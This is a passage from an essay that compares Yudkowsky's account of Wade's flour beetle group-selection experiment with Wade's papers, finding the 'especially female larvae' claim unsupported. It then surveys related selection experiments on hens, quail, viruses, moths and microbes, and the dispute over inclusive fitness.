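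Interactions between animals, which the early models left out, could also help explain why groups with many founders still respond to selection. David Sloan Wilson adds, in an essay for ProSocial World, that these interactions can enlarge small initial differences between groups. This explanation fits the results of selection for low numbers with 24 and 48 founders. It fits the results of selection for high numbers less well, because the same interactions were presumably present there but produced nothing that selection could act on.

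Other experiments confirmed that populations of flour beetles differ in heritable ways. *Population differentiation and the correlation among traits at the population level* reports genetic differences in population size and in the rate at which beetles leave, in both the red and the confused flour beetle. It also reports strong agreement with Wade's 1977 results. If the two traits vary together, selecting for large populations will also change how readily beetles leave.

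In 1991 Wade and Charles Goodnight published an experiment in *Science* that tested Sewall Wright's theory of how selection works in a species divided into many local populations. They imposed selection between populations every generation, every second generation or every third. Baer and colleagues note that population size responded most strongly to selection every second generation.

The most frequent selection did not produce the strongest response, though one might expect it to. This may be because crowding affects the next generation. Beetles from a crowded population grow up lighter and have fewer offspring, so the population may be smaller in the next cycle even if its genes favour high numbers. An experimenter who chooses the largest populations every time could therefore be choosing some for a temporary advantage. Baer and colleagues suggest a similar effect of mothers on daughters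 in their fish, but they do not show that it happened in the beetles.

Wade also studied cannibalism and kinship in *An Experimental Study of Kin Selection* (1980). In the example of the eight females, an egg eater benefits because seven of every eight eggs she finds belong to others. If the others are her sisters, she destroys many copies of her own genes, and the food must help her lay more eggs to make up for the loss. Larvae that eat sibling eggs also destroy copies of their own genes. Kin selection should therefore reduce cannibalism where relatives live together. Pointer and colleagues cite Wade's finding that cannibalism between certain life stages was lower in groups of close relatives.

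This result makes the selected lines harder to interpret. Wade started each population with a few beetles from a single parent population, so its members became more closely related with every cycle. This should have reduced the advantage of cannibalism over time, in the controls as well as in the high and low lines. If individual selection nevertheless shrank the controls to a quarter of their original size, the advantage of eating eggs must have been large. The decline is also a reason to consider seriously whether inbreeding depression contributed to it.

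### What the beetles did not have to face

Wade gave each new population fresh flour, so a population that had fouled its flour or eaten most of it passed none of the damage on to its descendants, and no population had to survive a famine. Wynne-Edwards's theory depends on that kind of lasting damage. The only advantage of a low count in Wade's low lines was that he would choose the population, so extra food does not explain why those lines became small.

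He also judged every population by its number of adults on a single day. A container with 20 adults and 150 larvae counted as a small population, even though it would soon be crowded if he left it alone. Slow development could therefore produce the same low count as laying few eggs or eating neighbours' young.

The high lines are closer to what could happen in the wild. Flour beetles disperse more when they are crowded, so a crowded population would send out more emigrants and might found more new populations, as it did in the laboratory. A wild population has no equally obvious way to gain from having few adults on a particular day. It would need some further benefit, such as a food supply that lasts longer, which the experiment did not include.

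Sinervo says Wade was careful to point out how stringent the experiment's conditions were. For example, new populations replaced the old ones every 37 days, little more than one beetle generation, whereas wild populations generally last much longer.

Wilson, writing for ProSocial World, responds to the charge that such experiments are artificial by saying that the groups form much as they might in nature, and that a critic who dislikes the conditions of one experiment should run another with different conditions. That is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses all laboratory work. Wade and McCauley did change the number of founders, and the response to selection for large populations disappeared when they used 24. To find out whether restraint evolves when it protects the food supply, an experimenter would have to let the beetles inherit the flour that their parents left.

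## How the essays' account of the beetles compares with Wade's papers

The beetles take up only a few sentences of *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, and Yudkowsky cites one source for them, the four-page report that Wade published in 1976. He makes five statements that a reader can check:

- Wade selected populations for few adults.
- The beetles did not restrain their breeding.
- The adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae".
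- They ate female larvae especially.
- Wade had to create conditions "too extreme to be found in Nature".

The first statement is correct. For nine cycles Wade chose the populations with the fewest adults and used them to found the next set. But these low lines were one of four treatments, and Yudkowsky doesn't mention the other three. Without comparing the low lines to the control lines, which Wade did not select as groups, nobody can tell which changes in the low lines came from group selection.

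### Whether the adults became cannibals

Flour beetles ate their young before Wade's experiment, so the question is whether selecting for small adult populations made them eat more. In January 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith retold the story in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, an essay about Yudkowsky's distrust of nature. He said in a footnote that he had looked at Wade's paper and did not see an increase in cannibalism there. On average, adults in Wade's low lines ate eggs and larvae at a lower rate than adults in the controls.

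A LessWrong reader replied by quoting the passage in which Wade examined the low populations individually and wrote that some "enjoy a higher cannibalism rate" than the controls. The reader concluded that group selection could produce baby-eating, as Yudkowsky described, but did not always do so.

That conclusion is sound, but the reader misread part of the quotation, and Carlsmith had read the averages correctly. Wade wrote that the low populations "exceeded or equalled" the controls on every trait he measured, and the reader added in brackets that this included increased cannibalism. It almost certainly meant less cannibalism, because Wade seems to have scored that trait by the young that survived it, so that a higher score on any trait favours a larger population. Wade also called it unexpected that the low populations nevertheless had far fewer adults, which would have been no surprise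 if they had been eating more of their young.

Yudkowsky's statement is therefore true of some low populations but not of the low lines as a whole. Populations with 16 founders diverge by chance even without selection, so a high rate of cannibalism in one of them need not be an adaptation.

It is also unclear whether adults ate the eggs, because Wade doesn't specify adults or larvae in the sentence that mentions the higher rate. Baer and colleagues, summarizing his later papers, attribute the evolution of population size to larvae eating eggs. Larvae can eat more eggs than adults. In *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae*, an experiment on the same species, larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven, and adult males ate the fewest.

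The controls make Yudkowsky's version harder to defend. Although nobody selected them for low numbers, they shrank from over 200 adults to about 50 through individual selection and perhaps inbreeding. The lines selected for low numbers ended at 20, so about 150 of the 180 or so adults that a typical low population lost would probably have been lost without group selection. Adult cannibalism was also heavier, on average, in the controls, though someone who knew only the essay would suppose that selection between groups had turned peaceful beetles into cannibals.

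Yudkowsky also leaves out the high lines, whose adults ate fewer eggs and larvae than adults in the controls did. Selection for crowded populations had apparently reduced cannibalism, or at least kept it from increasing, which is a kind of restraint, though not the kind Wynne-Edwards proposed.

### The female larvae

Neither Carlsmith nor the reader who replied to him found anything about female larvae in Wade's paper. Carlsmith wondered whether the result came from a different paper, but no source for it has been found. Baer and colleagues and Pointer and colleagues both discuss Wade's later work on cannibalism, but neither group describes beetles that prefer female victims.

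Researchers tell male and female flour beetles apart as pupae, so Wade could only have inferred a preference for eating female larvae from a shortage of females among the survivors. If a population produced 100 larvae of each sex, and cannibals ate 60 of the females and 40 of the males, females would make up 40 percent of the survivors. In a sample of 100 pupae, chance typically shifts that figure by about 5 points, so Wade would probably have noticed a bias this large but not a slight one.

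Wade recorded the sex ratio of pupae that had survived adult cannibalism. The LessWrong reader argued that if some populations had targeted females, the sex ratio should have varied among the low populations, and saw no sign of that in the results. All the low populations could still have shared a bias, which would have appeared in their average sex ratio instead, but the paper gives no reason to believe they did.

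The reader suggested that Yudkowsky might have assumed killing females was the most efficient way to hold a population down. Killing females rather than males would have made no difference to Wade's count in the same cycle, because a dead larva of either sex lowers the number of adults by one. The effect would come a cycle later. If Wade drew his 16 founders without regard to sex, a population that was 40 percent female would supply six or seven egg-layers instead of eight.

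Another possibility, though only a guess, is that "especially females" came from a garbled memory of a real sex difference. Female beetles eat more eggs than males do, so the phrase may originally have described the cannibals and not their victims.

The detail matters more in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, where Yudkowsky builds a thought experiment on it. In the text at Read the Sequences, he first imagines a tribe whose members eat each other's children, "especially the girls". A few paragraphs later the plan is simply to "cannibalize the girls", and he calls eating others' daughters "a no-brainer" in evolutionary terms. The beetle experiments provide no evidence for this focus on girls.

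### Whether any beetles held back

Yudkowsky asks whether the insects restrained their breeding and lived "in quiet peace with enough food for all", and answers no. He is right about the breeding on average, because females in the low lines laid at least as many eggs as control females. But Wade reported that females in some low populations laid fewer eggs than control females. This was at least part of the reason those populations stayed small, and it is close to the outcome that Yudkowsky says did not occur.

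The females' reduced egg-laying may not have been breeding restraint in the full sense. A heritable tendency to lay fewer eggs would qualify, since it would leave a female with fewer descendants in her own container while making Wade more likely to choose the whole population. But inbred females also lay fewer eggs, because they are in poor condition.

A biologist could test whether inbreeding or restraint explains the low laying by crossing beetles from different low-laying populations. Most of the damage from inbreeding comes from harmful genes that have an effect only when an animal inherits two copies, and separate populations will usually have accumulated different ones. If inbreeding was the cause, daughters of the cross should therefore lay a normal number of eggs. If they still laid few, restraint would be a better explanation.

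### Conditions too extreme for nature

In the essay, Wade gets his idea because nature can't supply the conditions group selection needs to win. *Anthropomorphic Optimism* calls those conditions nearly impossible. But Wade thought his result mattered for the many wild species that live in partly isolated populations, and two years later he argued that models of group selection had been biased against it.

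Yudkowsky is right that the laboratory conditions were severe. No beetles migrated, and Wade replaced whole populations about once a generation. The review *Experimental studies of group selection* finds that group selection occurred in every experiment and was often as strong as individual selection. It adds that the experimenters controlled how the groups formed. Such results show what happens once a species has the right structure, but not how many species have it.

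Wade's results also bear on how extreme the population structure has to be for group selection. If groups respond more strongly than the models predict, group selection can work in less favourable conditions than the models implied. But selection for large populations stopped working when Wade and McCauley started them with 24 beetles instead of 12, and many wild groups are bigger than that. Yudkowsky's premise was that nature never provides suitable conditions, and the beetle experiments neither prove nor refute it.

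### Few adults and surviving a famine

Yudkowsky's description of what Wade selected for changes during the essay. He first describes it accurately as "low numbers of adults per subpopulation", then as "small subpopulation sizes", and later, when he explains what the group selectionists should have predicted, as "small subpopulation sizes resistant to famine". Wade gave every new population fresh flour, so his procedure did not include famine, which in Wynne-Edwards's theory is the reason for keeping numbers low.

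One reader of the essay objected that the beetles supported group selection. The reader argued that if low numbers keep a population from exhausting its food, it doesn't matter whether the animals lay fewer eggs or eat their young. This is reasonable, but it applies to only some of the ways a population can stay small.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, Wade would have scored all three low populations the same, since each had 20 new adults on the day of the count. But 196 young escape being eaten in the population that develops slowly, compared with 28 in the one with many cannibals and 28 in the one that lays few eggs. The slow developers have seven times as many young eating the flour as either of the others, and they would run out of flour first.

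Selection by famine would therefore weed out the slow developers, which did well under Wade's rule, but it might not distinguish cannibals from females that lay few eggs. Cannibals that eat eggs would save about as much food as restrained breeders while also gaining an advantage over their neighbours, so Yudkowsky could be right about famine. If they eat older larvae or pupae, they save less food, because the victims have already used up flour. Wade's experiment can't settle the matter because it didn't include famine.

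Wade's results, if anything, supported Wynne-Edwards on the point his critics disputed most, which was whether selection between groups could ever be strong enough to matter. They do not show that his prediction failed.

### What is left of the surprise

Even so, if the essay's lesson is that a criterion can be met in many ways besides the one people hope for, Wade's account supports it better than Yudkowsky's does. Wade applied one simple criterion, and different populations met it in different ways. Some ate their young, and others grew up too slowly for Wade to count them as adults. Slow growth is in some ways a stranger outcome than cannibalism, because the uncounted beetles were still there.

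The defence has limits, because both Wade and Wynne-Edwards knew about cannibalism. Wade chose it as one of the traits to measure, and flour beetle researchers knew that it regulated the beetles' numbers. Wade was surprised instead that populations with such good averages could be so small. Wynne-Edwards, the best known of the group selectionists, counted cannibalism in *Animal Dispersion* among the ways animal groups regulate their numbers, so the idea had occurred to at least one of them, contrary to what Yudkowsky supposed.

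Yudkowsky also wrote that selection for small numbers would "of course" favour beetles that ate others' young, and that this was "massively obvious in retrospect". That prediction would have been right about some of the low populations but wrong about their average. In the same essay, he warned against singling out one answer from many because it appeals to the imagination, and cannibalism was by far the most vivid of several answers here.

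### How the story spread

Yudkowsky repeated the claim about female larvae in 2008. The following year he published *Three Worlds Collide*, a science fiction story in which humans meet the Babyeaters, crystalline, insect-like aliens that eat their own children. Their word for "good" translates as "to eat children", and they kept the practice even after gaining the power to change it. In the comments on *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, a reader asked whether the Babyeaters came from the essay, but nobody answered there. The resemblance is only partial, since the cannibals in the essay eat other individuals' young.

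Another commenter in the same discussion had called Yudkowsky's report of the beetle study "not completely accurate" and quoted from it. The next comments on the page do not address this criticism.

Other readers drew stronger conclusions from the experiment than Yudkowsky had. One of them, defending *Anthropomorphic Optimism* against a supporter of group selection, wrote that Wade's experiment had disproved the idea that selection could favour genes that harm the individual and help the group. Wade had concluded nearly the opposite, that selection between groups could overcome strong individual selection.

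LessWrong later reran the essay for new readers. The summary in *Seq Rerun The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* describes a key case of "pre-1960s" biologists going wrong by anthropomorphizing evolution, although Wynne-Edwards published his book in 1962. When Yudkowsky's essays came out as a book in 2015, both essays that mention the beetles still contained the phrase "especially female larvae". Each now had a footnote to Wade's 1976 report, which does not support that phrase.

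Nine years after the book, Carlsmith looked at the paper, as the footnote invites readers to do. He kept the beetles in his main text but added in parentheses that he did not see the result in the paper. His own argument, that people in Yudkowsky's tradition see nature as indifferent to what they care about, doesn't depend on the beetles. He also had a real example of baby-eating, a mother crab that feeds on her own young.

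## Other experiments that selected on groups or on population structure

Yudkowsky relied on a single experiment, which cannot show whether selecting groups usually has ugly results. Other researchers have selected groups of hens, quail, plants and microbes. Some instead changed how far insects or viruses could spread and let natural selection act. In most of these experiments individuals evolved to harm each other less, and the bloodiest result came from breeding the best individuals rather than the best groups.

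### Hens chosen by the cage

Laying hens housed together peck each other, sometimes to death, so egg producers commonly trim their beaks. In 1982 William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, began breeding White Leghorns to cope better with shared cages. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes how he housed the daughters of each cock as a group, then kept or rejected the whole group based on its survival and egg production.

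| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. A hen laying at the old rate for 348 days would have produced 181 eggs, twice the original number. Deaths in the sixth generation were about as rare as among unselected hens living alone (9.1 percent), so there was probably little killing left to prevent. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

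Conditions can change from one generation to the next, so comparing different hens at the same time gives better evidence. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, report such a comparison, with untrimmed hens kept in 12-hen cages under full light. By 58 weeks of age, 20 percent of the group-selected hens had died, compared with 54 percent of a randomly bred line from the same original stock and 89 percent of a commercial line. The commercial line also came from that stock, but its breeders had continued to select hens by their egg records in single-bird cages.

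The commercial hens were excellent layers when they lived alone, better than the group-selected hens, which were better than the randomly bred ones. Their breeders had successfully selected for more eggs per hen. But the breeders' records gave no sign of the deaths, because a single-bird cage can't show what a hen does to her neighbours.

The published papers describe the violent line as the commercial strain, whose breeders had chosen it from hens kept alone. It therefore differed from the line Muir bred from the best cages in its housing and breeders as well as in the level of selection, which makes it harder to attribute the contrast to the level of selection alone. David Sloan Wilson gives a simpler account in an essay for ProSocial World, in which the violent line became "a nation of psychopaths" after Muir bred it for six generations from the best hen in each cage.

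Breeding for production does not always make poultry more aggressive. *A Hypothesis and Review of the Relationship between Selection for Improved Production* cites one study in which hens selected for high egg production were more aggressive than unselected hens, and another in which the most efficient hens were less aggressive than inefficient ones.

### When the best individuals make bad neighbours

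Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain how breeding from the best individuals can backfire. In a cage of n animals, an animal's genes affect its own performance once and that of its cage mates n − 1 times. The total effect is therefore

own effect + (n − 1) × effect on each cage mate

Suppose a gene lengthens a hen's life by 10 days but shortens the life of each of her 11 cage mates by 2 days. Each carrier then reduces the cage's total lifespan by 12 days. A breeder who selects the longest-lived hens will still tend to pick carriers, while one who selects the cages with the longest total lifespan will tend to reject carriers.

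Ellen and colleagues used measurements from crossbred hens to predict the change in survival, in days, after one generation of selection at the same intensity in each case.

| | Unrelated cage mates | Half sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing individual hens | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Choosing whole cages | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

Choosing individuals works better when hens are caged with their sisters, because a hen that carries genes for pecking probably has sisters that carry them too. Their pecking shortens her life, which makes the breeder less likely to choose her. In a purebred line, by contrast, the two methods gave almost the same prediction for unrelated hens, a gain of nearly 10 days. Genes that helped those hens survive did not, on balance, hurt their cage mates.

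Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, directly tested the effect of relatedness among cage mates. They kept quail in cages of 16 and selected for weight at 43 days, counting dead birds as weighing nothing. They bred two lines, one in which half siblings shared a cage and one in which cage mates came from different families. In both lines they used the same statistical method to rank individual birds rather than whole cages.

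The family line gained 1.30 grams per "mini generation", a fifth of a full generation. The other line gained 0.13 grams, too little to distinguish from zero. In the second half of the experiment, 6.6 percent of birds in the family line died, compared with 8.5 percent in the other. This difference was statistically significant but much smaller than in the hens.

Their estimates of how the birds affected one another explain most of this. By these estimates, each gram that selection adds to a quail through its own growth genes reduces the combined weight of its 15 cage mates by about 0.73 grams, so the cage gains only 0.27 grams. But quail differ about three times as much in their total genetic effect, which includes the effect on cage mates, as in their genetic effect on their own weight. Housing relatives together let selection act on these larger differences.

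Wilson argues in his essay that kinship can't explain Muir's results with hens, because siblings shared cages under both methods of selection. His argument doesn't fit the published comparison, because the commercial hens' records came from single cages. In the quail, the kinship of cage mates was the only planned difference between the lines. Selection between groups still occurred, since putting relatives together is one way to make groups differ.

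### Viruses and bacteria that held back

In a second kind of experiment, the experimenter controls only how organisms move about. This is closer to natural selection than breeding is, because no one chooses which groups to keep.

In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues reported in *Nature* on an experiment with T4, a virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. They kept virus and bacteria in many small wells and moved some of them from well to well. In some sets of wells the migrants came only from neighbouring wells, and in others they could come from anywhere. They found "rapacious" viruses that displaced "prudent" ones in a shared well, although a well of prudent viruses produced more virus than a well of rapacious ones. Prudent viruses dominated when migration was local, and rapacious viruses dominated when migrants could come from anywhere.

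A hypothetical example shows why the pattern of migration could matter this much. Suppose there are 100 wells of prudent viruses and 100 of rapacious ones. A well with only prudent viruses yields 100 viruses, and a well with any rapacious viruses yields 40, all rapacious. If rapacious migrants reach 30 of the prudent wells, there are then 7,000 prudent viruses and 5,200 rapacious ones. If they reach 60, there are 4,000 prudent viruses and 6,400 rapacious ones. Local migration keeps down the number of prudent wells they reach, because many of the wells near a rapacious one are rapacious too.

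A follow-up, *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens* (2010), traced the rapacious strategy to mutations at one place in the virus's genes. A small genetic change could therefore make a virus rapacious, much as Yudkowsky supposed one could make an animal a cannibal, but rapacious viruses still lost where migration was local.

In a later experiment on bacteria, local movement alone was not enough for restraint to evolve. Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, used three strains of *E. coli*: one that made poisons, one that was sensitive to them, and one that was resistant. The poisoner killed the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the poisoner. A patch of resistant bacteria that grew very fast would wipe out the poisoners around it, and the sensitive strain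 would then move in and replace it.

The researchers moved the bacteria to fresh medium every 12 hours and later tested how well the resistant strain competed against its own ancestor. The strain competed worst when it had evolved alongside the other two strains with only local migration, presumably because it grew more slowly. It competed much better when it had evolved alone or when migrants could go anywhere. Restraint evolved only where fast growth damaged the fast growers' own patch and the damage stayed local. Wynne-Edwards's theory depends on the same condition, which was missing from Wade's experiment.

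Michael Boots and Michael Mealor studied a virus of the Indian meal moth, whose larvae live inside their food. They stiffened the food of some populations so that the larvae moved less. *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations* (Yong, 2008) reports that after 40 weeks, or about eight moth generations, viruses from the stiff food were three times less infective than viruses from the soft food. In stiff food, a highly infective virus soon runs out of uninfected larvae within reach.

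Supporters of group selection took the results from both viruses as evidence for Wynne-Edwards's theory. Wild, Gardner and West (2009), in *Adaptation and the evolution of parasite virulence in a connected world*, replied with a model in which each parasite maximizes its own inclusive fitness. A parasite whose offspring stay nearby gains less from producing more of them, because they compete with it and its relatives for the same few hosts. This leads to lower virulence without any appeal to the good of the group. Wild and colleagues accept that kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent, but they object to the further claim that adaptations are for the benefit of the group, which they expect to be true only where its members have no conflict of interest.

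Their argument affects how biologists should describe the viruses' restraint, but the restraint evolved either way. In his replies to Rosser, Yudkowsky agreed that the structure it evolved from was real.

Local movement can make parasites more virulent rather than milder, as Vigneux, Bashey and colleagues found in *Low migration decreases interference competition among parasites and increases virulence*. Unrelated parasites that share a host may spend much of their effort attacking one another. Relatives gain less from fighting each other, and parasites that fight less can do more damage to the host.

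### Moths that ate fewer of their neighbours

The moth larvae also eat each other. Boots, Childs and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental evidence that local interactions select against selfish behaviour*, used stiffer food again, this time to see how it affected cannibalism. They set up 15 populations, three on each of five foods that ranged from soft to stiff, and started each population with 15 males and 15 females. In tests, larvae in the stiffest food moved less than half as far as those in the softest. Females lay their eggs in clutches, so a larva that hardly moves will mostly meet its siblings.

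After about ten generations the researchers raised two more generations from every population on standard food, so that any difference they found would be inherited. They then put 25 pairs of larvae from each population together and checked after four hours whether one larva in each pair had eaten the other. The stiffer the food in which a population had evolved, the less cannibalism there was (p = 0.011).

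That result is suggestive but not especially strong. When the researchers left out any one of the five foods, the trend kept roughly the same slope but was no longer statistically significant. The populations in the stiffest food were also less dense than the others. Larvae there may have met fewer victims of any kind, which could have weakened selection for cannibalism even if kinship had no effect.

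Of these experiments, this one bears most directly on Yudkowsky's story, in which cannibalism obviously beats restraint. Cannibalism was already common in the experiment, the experimenters did not select against it, and natural selection made it rarer when neighbours were likely to be kin. An unbiased biologist would need to know which animals a cannibal was likely to meet before predicting either outcome.

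The moth experiment counts against a broad reading of the parable, in which selection in a divided population tends towards baby-eating. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that selecting for few adults can produce cannibals, since Boots and colleagues never selected for population size. The amount of division also matters. If every larva saved had displaced a sibling, Taylor's cancellation would have left cannibalism unchanged, so Boots and colleagues infer that the populations had some room for extra young.

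### Weak responses and odd ones

In the 1980s, Charles Goodnight selected the small cress *Arabidopsis* for leaf area. Leaf area responded when he selected whole groups of plants. Ellen and colleagues say it did not respond when he selected individual plants, while the review *Experimental studies of group selection* says that selecting individuals for large leaves produced plants with smaller ones. A large-leaved plant may owe its size partly to shading its neighbours, so its descendants would shade each other if grown together in a pot. The same review describes flour beetles that became less likely to emigrate after being selected for higher emigration.

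Selection that takes neighbours into account can also achieve little. Ellen and colleagues describe an attempt to reduce cannibalism in a commercial breeding programme, where the breeders ranked hens by how long their caged relatives lived. In the three generations with a full comparison, hens from the high-survival line lived 26 to 29 days longer than hens from a low-survival line. But they outlived unselected hens by only 13 days in one generation and 19 in another, and died 12 days sooner in the generation between. The breeders had to mate the birds before most of the deaths occurred, so they had little information to select on.

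In pigs, a single generation of selection for genes that help pen mates to grow made no difference to growth. But the selected pigs bit each other's ears less and did less damage to tails, which weights alone would not have shown. The researchers had limited harmful behaviour for the animals' welfare, which may have hidden an effect on growth.

Wilson and his student William Swenson selected whole communities of soil microbes. They sterilized pots of soil, added six grams of living soil from one well-mixed source to each, and grew *Arabidopsis* in them. In one treatment, they started each new set of pots with soil from under the largest plants, and in the other, with soil from under the smallest. Each sample contained millions of microbes of hundreds of species, so the pots began almost identical. The pots still diverged, with some growing a mat of algae and others not, and over several rounds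 the two treatments came to produce plants of different sizes.

Wilson takes this as proof that differences between communities can be inherited, and it is good evidence of that. It is weaker evidence that selection made the microbes helpful, because the two treatments could have diverged through one soil getting better or the other getting worse.

In a 2019 paper in *Microbiome*, Robyn Wright and colleagues described selecting communities of marine microbes for breaking down chitin, the material of crab shells. The fast degraders did their work early. If the researchers waited too long before choosing, they passed on other microbes, which lived off the degraders or their products and had since taken over. Selection worked well only when the researchers kept adjusting the time of the transfer. Wade's experiment had a similar weakness because it relied on a single count on day 37.

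In 2025 Michael Barnett, Lena Meister and Paul Rainey reported in *Science* on selection among lineages of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. Each lineage had to switch repeatedly between a form that makes cellulose and one that does not, and it could switch only by mutating. The researchers eliminated lineages that failed to produce the required form and replaced them with copies of successful ones. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times as often as before, turning cellulose production on and off. Selecting for the right form at the right time had produced a better way of switching forms, which was surprising but hardly ugly.

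### How often group selection worked

In 1997 Charles Goodnight and Lori Stevens reviewed the experiments to date. By Wilson's account, they concluded that selection between groups had been effective in every laboratory experiment, including those where selection within groups opposed it. That conclusion needs some qualification, because Wade and McCauley's larger groups of beetles had not responded to selection for high numbers. Researchers may also be slower to publish experiments that found no effect.

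Goodnight and Stevens's review judges group selection by whether the chosen trait moved in the chosen direction. By that standard, a beetle population that stays small by eating its young is as successful as a cage of peaceful hens. Their finding therefore supports the view that group selection can be strong, but it is little evidence of whether people will like what it produces.

### Where the harm was counted

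The most obvious difference between the hen and beetle experiments is what the experimenter measured. Muir selected cages for keeping their members alive, so a hen that killed her cagemates lowered her own family's score. If he had instead selected the cages with the fewest hens left at the end of the year, which is close to Wade's rule for the low lines, the same method would very probably have favoured the killers. Someone who took each criterion literally and knew how the animals behaved would have expected both results, though the beetles' slow development would still have been hard to guess.

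Relatedness favors less harmful behavior, as the quail and the moths show, but selecting groups on a bad criterion can overcome that effect. The beetles in each of Wade's populations selected for low numbers were also close relatives, yet some of those populations had more cannibalism than the controls.

Harm persisted or grew when the victim's fate did not affect selection. Commercial breeders housed each hen alone, so their records could not show how she affected cage mates. Similarly, the host of a well-coordinated set of parasites is outside the group that benefits from their cooperation. Restraint was also easier to get when the individual sacrificed little. A hen with food in front of her loses little by not pecking her sister, whereas a fox that raises fewer cubs directly reduces its own reproductive success.

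### From the laboratory to the wild

Muir and his colleagues on the quail study suggest that conditions for effective multilevel selection may be common in nature. They calculate that a breeder can get most of the benefit of group selection by giving the group's performance only a fifth of the weight. But a breeder chooses that weight, while in the wild it depends on how much a group's success affects which genes survive. A breeding experiment can't measure that effect because the breeder sets it in advance, for example by filling new cages with the offspring of hens from the cages that laid well.

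The experiments on movement avoid part of this problem because the experimenters did not do the selecting. But they held migration constant, and in nature movement can also evolve. Boots and colleagues point out that cannibalism may favour animals that travel further from home, which would mix the population and weaken the structure that kept cannibalism in check.

They found little evidence on the question from natural populations. Their best example was sea squirts, which live fixed to rocks and filter food from the water. Species that live in clusters reject the eggs and larvae of their own kind, while species that live apart usually eat them. Their theory predicts this pattern, but clustered and solitary species also differ in other ways. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* (2025) reports that, even for social behaviour in general, it is largely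 unknown how selection on individuals compares with selection on the structure of their groups.

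## Where biologists stand on group selection today

Few biologists now deny that selection between groups can change a population in the laboratory. They disagree about how much it matters in nature and whether "group selection" is a useful name for it. Yudkowsky wrote that the group selectionists "ultimately lost the scientific argument". Specialists have read models and data that outsiders haven't, so their opinions are evidence, but many have spent their careers on one side. Points that both sides accept are therefore stronger evidence than the majority view within one side.

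Biologists agree that it was wrong to explain a trait by saying that it was good for the species, as the loose reasoning of the early 1960s did. In *The Controversy over Multilevel Selection*, Turchin supports the modern theory but says that biologists had thoroughly discredited the "naïve" version by the 1970s. Greene, McPeek and colleagues (2025), in *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, also support the modern theory, and they call the story that lemmings throw themselves off cliffs to control their numbers "thoroughly debunked".

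### The case for multilevel selection

Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued for reviving group selection in their 1994 article and their book *Unto Others* (1998). They thought biologists kept finding group selection and calling it something else. In the earlier example of two groups of 100 animals, altruists did worse than their selfish neighbours within each group but better on average across the two groups combined. A biologist who looked only at the combined averages would conclude that individual selection favoured altruism.

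Sober and Wilson called this the averaging fallacy. Whichever trait spreads will have the higher average fitness, so a biologist who reasons this way can never find group selection. They made a similar point about Dawkins's argument that genes, unlike groups, last long enough for selection to act on them. Genes pass from parent to offspring in every kind of selection, so their persistence can't show whether a gene spread by helping its carrier or its carrier's group.

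In 2011 Wilson and a colleague listed eight criticisms of group selection that they thought biologists could permanently drop. They hoped authors could then use the term openly without trouble from journal reviewers, which suggests that many reviewers still objected to it.

Supporters of group selection can now cite many studies. *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (Marín et al., 2026) found 280 published between 1976 and 2024, 180 of them experiments and 100 from the field. Nearly 200 have appeared since 2012. But the review counted a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, even if selection between individuals was stronger. It also defined multilevel selection broadly, including any case where an individual's success depends on the make-up of its group, so a plant that sets fewer seeds because its neighbours shade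 it could qualify.

The review's most useful evidence on the strength of group selection comes from 21 studies, nearly all of wild populations. Each measured how an individual's success depended on its own size, or a similar trait, and on its neighbours' average for that trait. In a 1995 study of jewelweed, a woodland plant, the neighbours' effect was stronger and worked in the opposite direction. In other studies the two effects were similar, or the individual's own trait mattered much more. Marín and colleagues conclude that biologists have to judge each case separately.

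These results conflict with little that Yudkowsky wrote. He doubted only that selection between groups could build complex adaptations at the individual's expense, and detecting selection between groups doesn't settle whether it can.

### The case for inclusive fitness

Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner set out the opposing case in two articles in 2007 and 2008. They accepted that the new models of group selection were mathematically sound, but thought inclusive fitness explained the same things more simply and made it clearer what to measure. They also worried that people who learned the new theory would slip back into the old one and again claim that animals act for the good of the group.

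The dispute became much more heated in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked inclusive fitness in *Nature*. They wanted to explain why ants, bees and other insects evolved workers that don't breed. The usual explanation is that a worker helps her mother raise sisters who share her genes. The three researchers argued that close kinship was a result of colony life, not its cause, and that biologists could explain the workers without inclusive fitness.

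*What's wrong with evolutionary biology?* summarizes the dispute over inclusive fitness. Critics said that inclusive fitness often describes genetic change badly when interactions are complex, has produced few truly quantitative predictions, and is never needed for a full description of genetic change. Defenders replied that it is a theory of adaptation and doesn't try to describe every genetic change. By focusing on the part of evolution that tends to improve how well organisms work, it has explained many puzzling traits, including suicidal self-sacrifice.

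*Nature* printed several replies in 2011, and *Two Genealogies of Human Values* says that 137 researchers signed one of them. Dawkins later cited such a list as evidence that evolutionary scientists shared his rejection of group selection. E. O. Wilson answered that if science depended on polls, people would still believe in phlogiston.

David Sloan Wilson argues in ProSocial World's *The tide of opinion on group selection has turned* that the letter's signatories objected to the dismissal of inclusive fitness, not to anyone's preference for group selection. The letter is strong evidence that specialists value inclusive fitness, but much weaker evidence of what they think about group selection, because a biologist could accept both methods and still sign.

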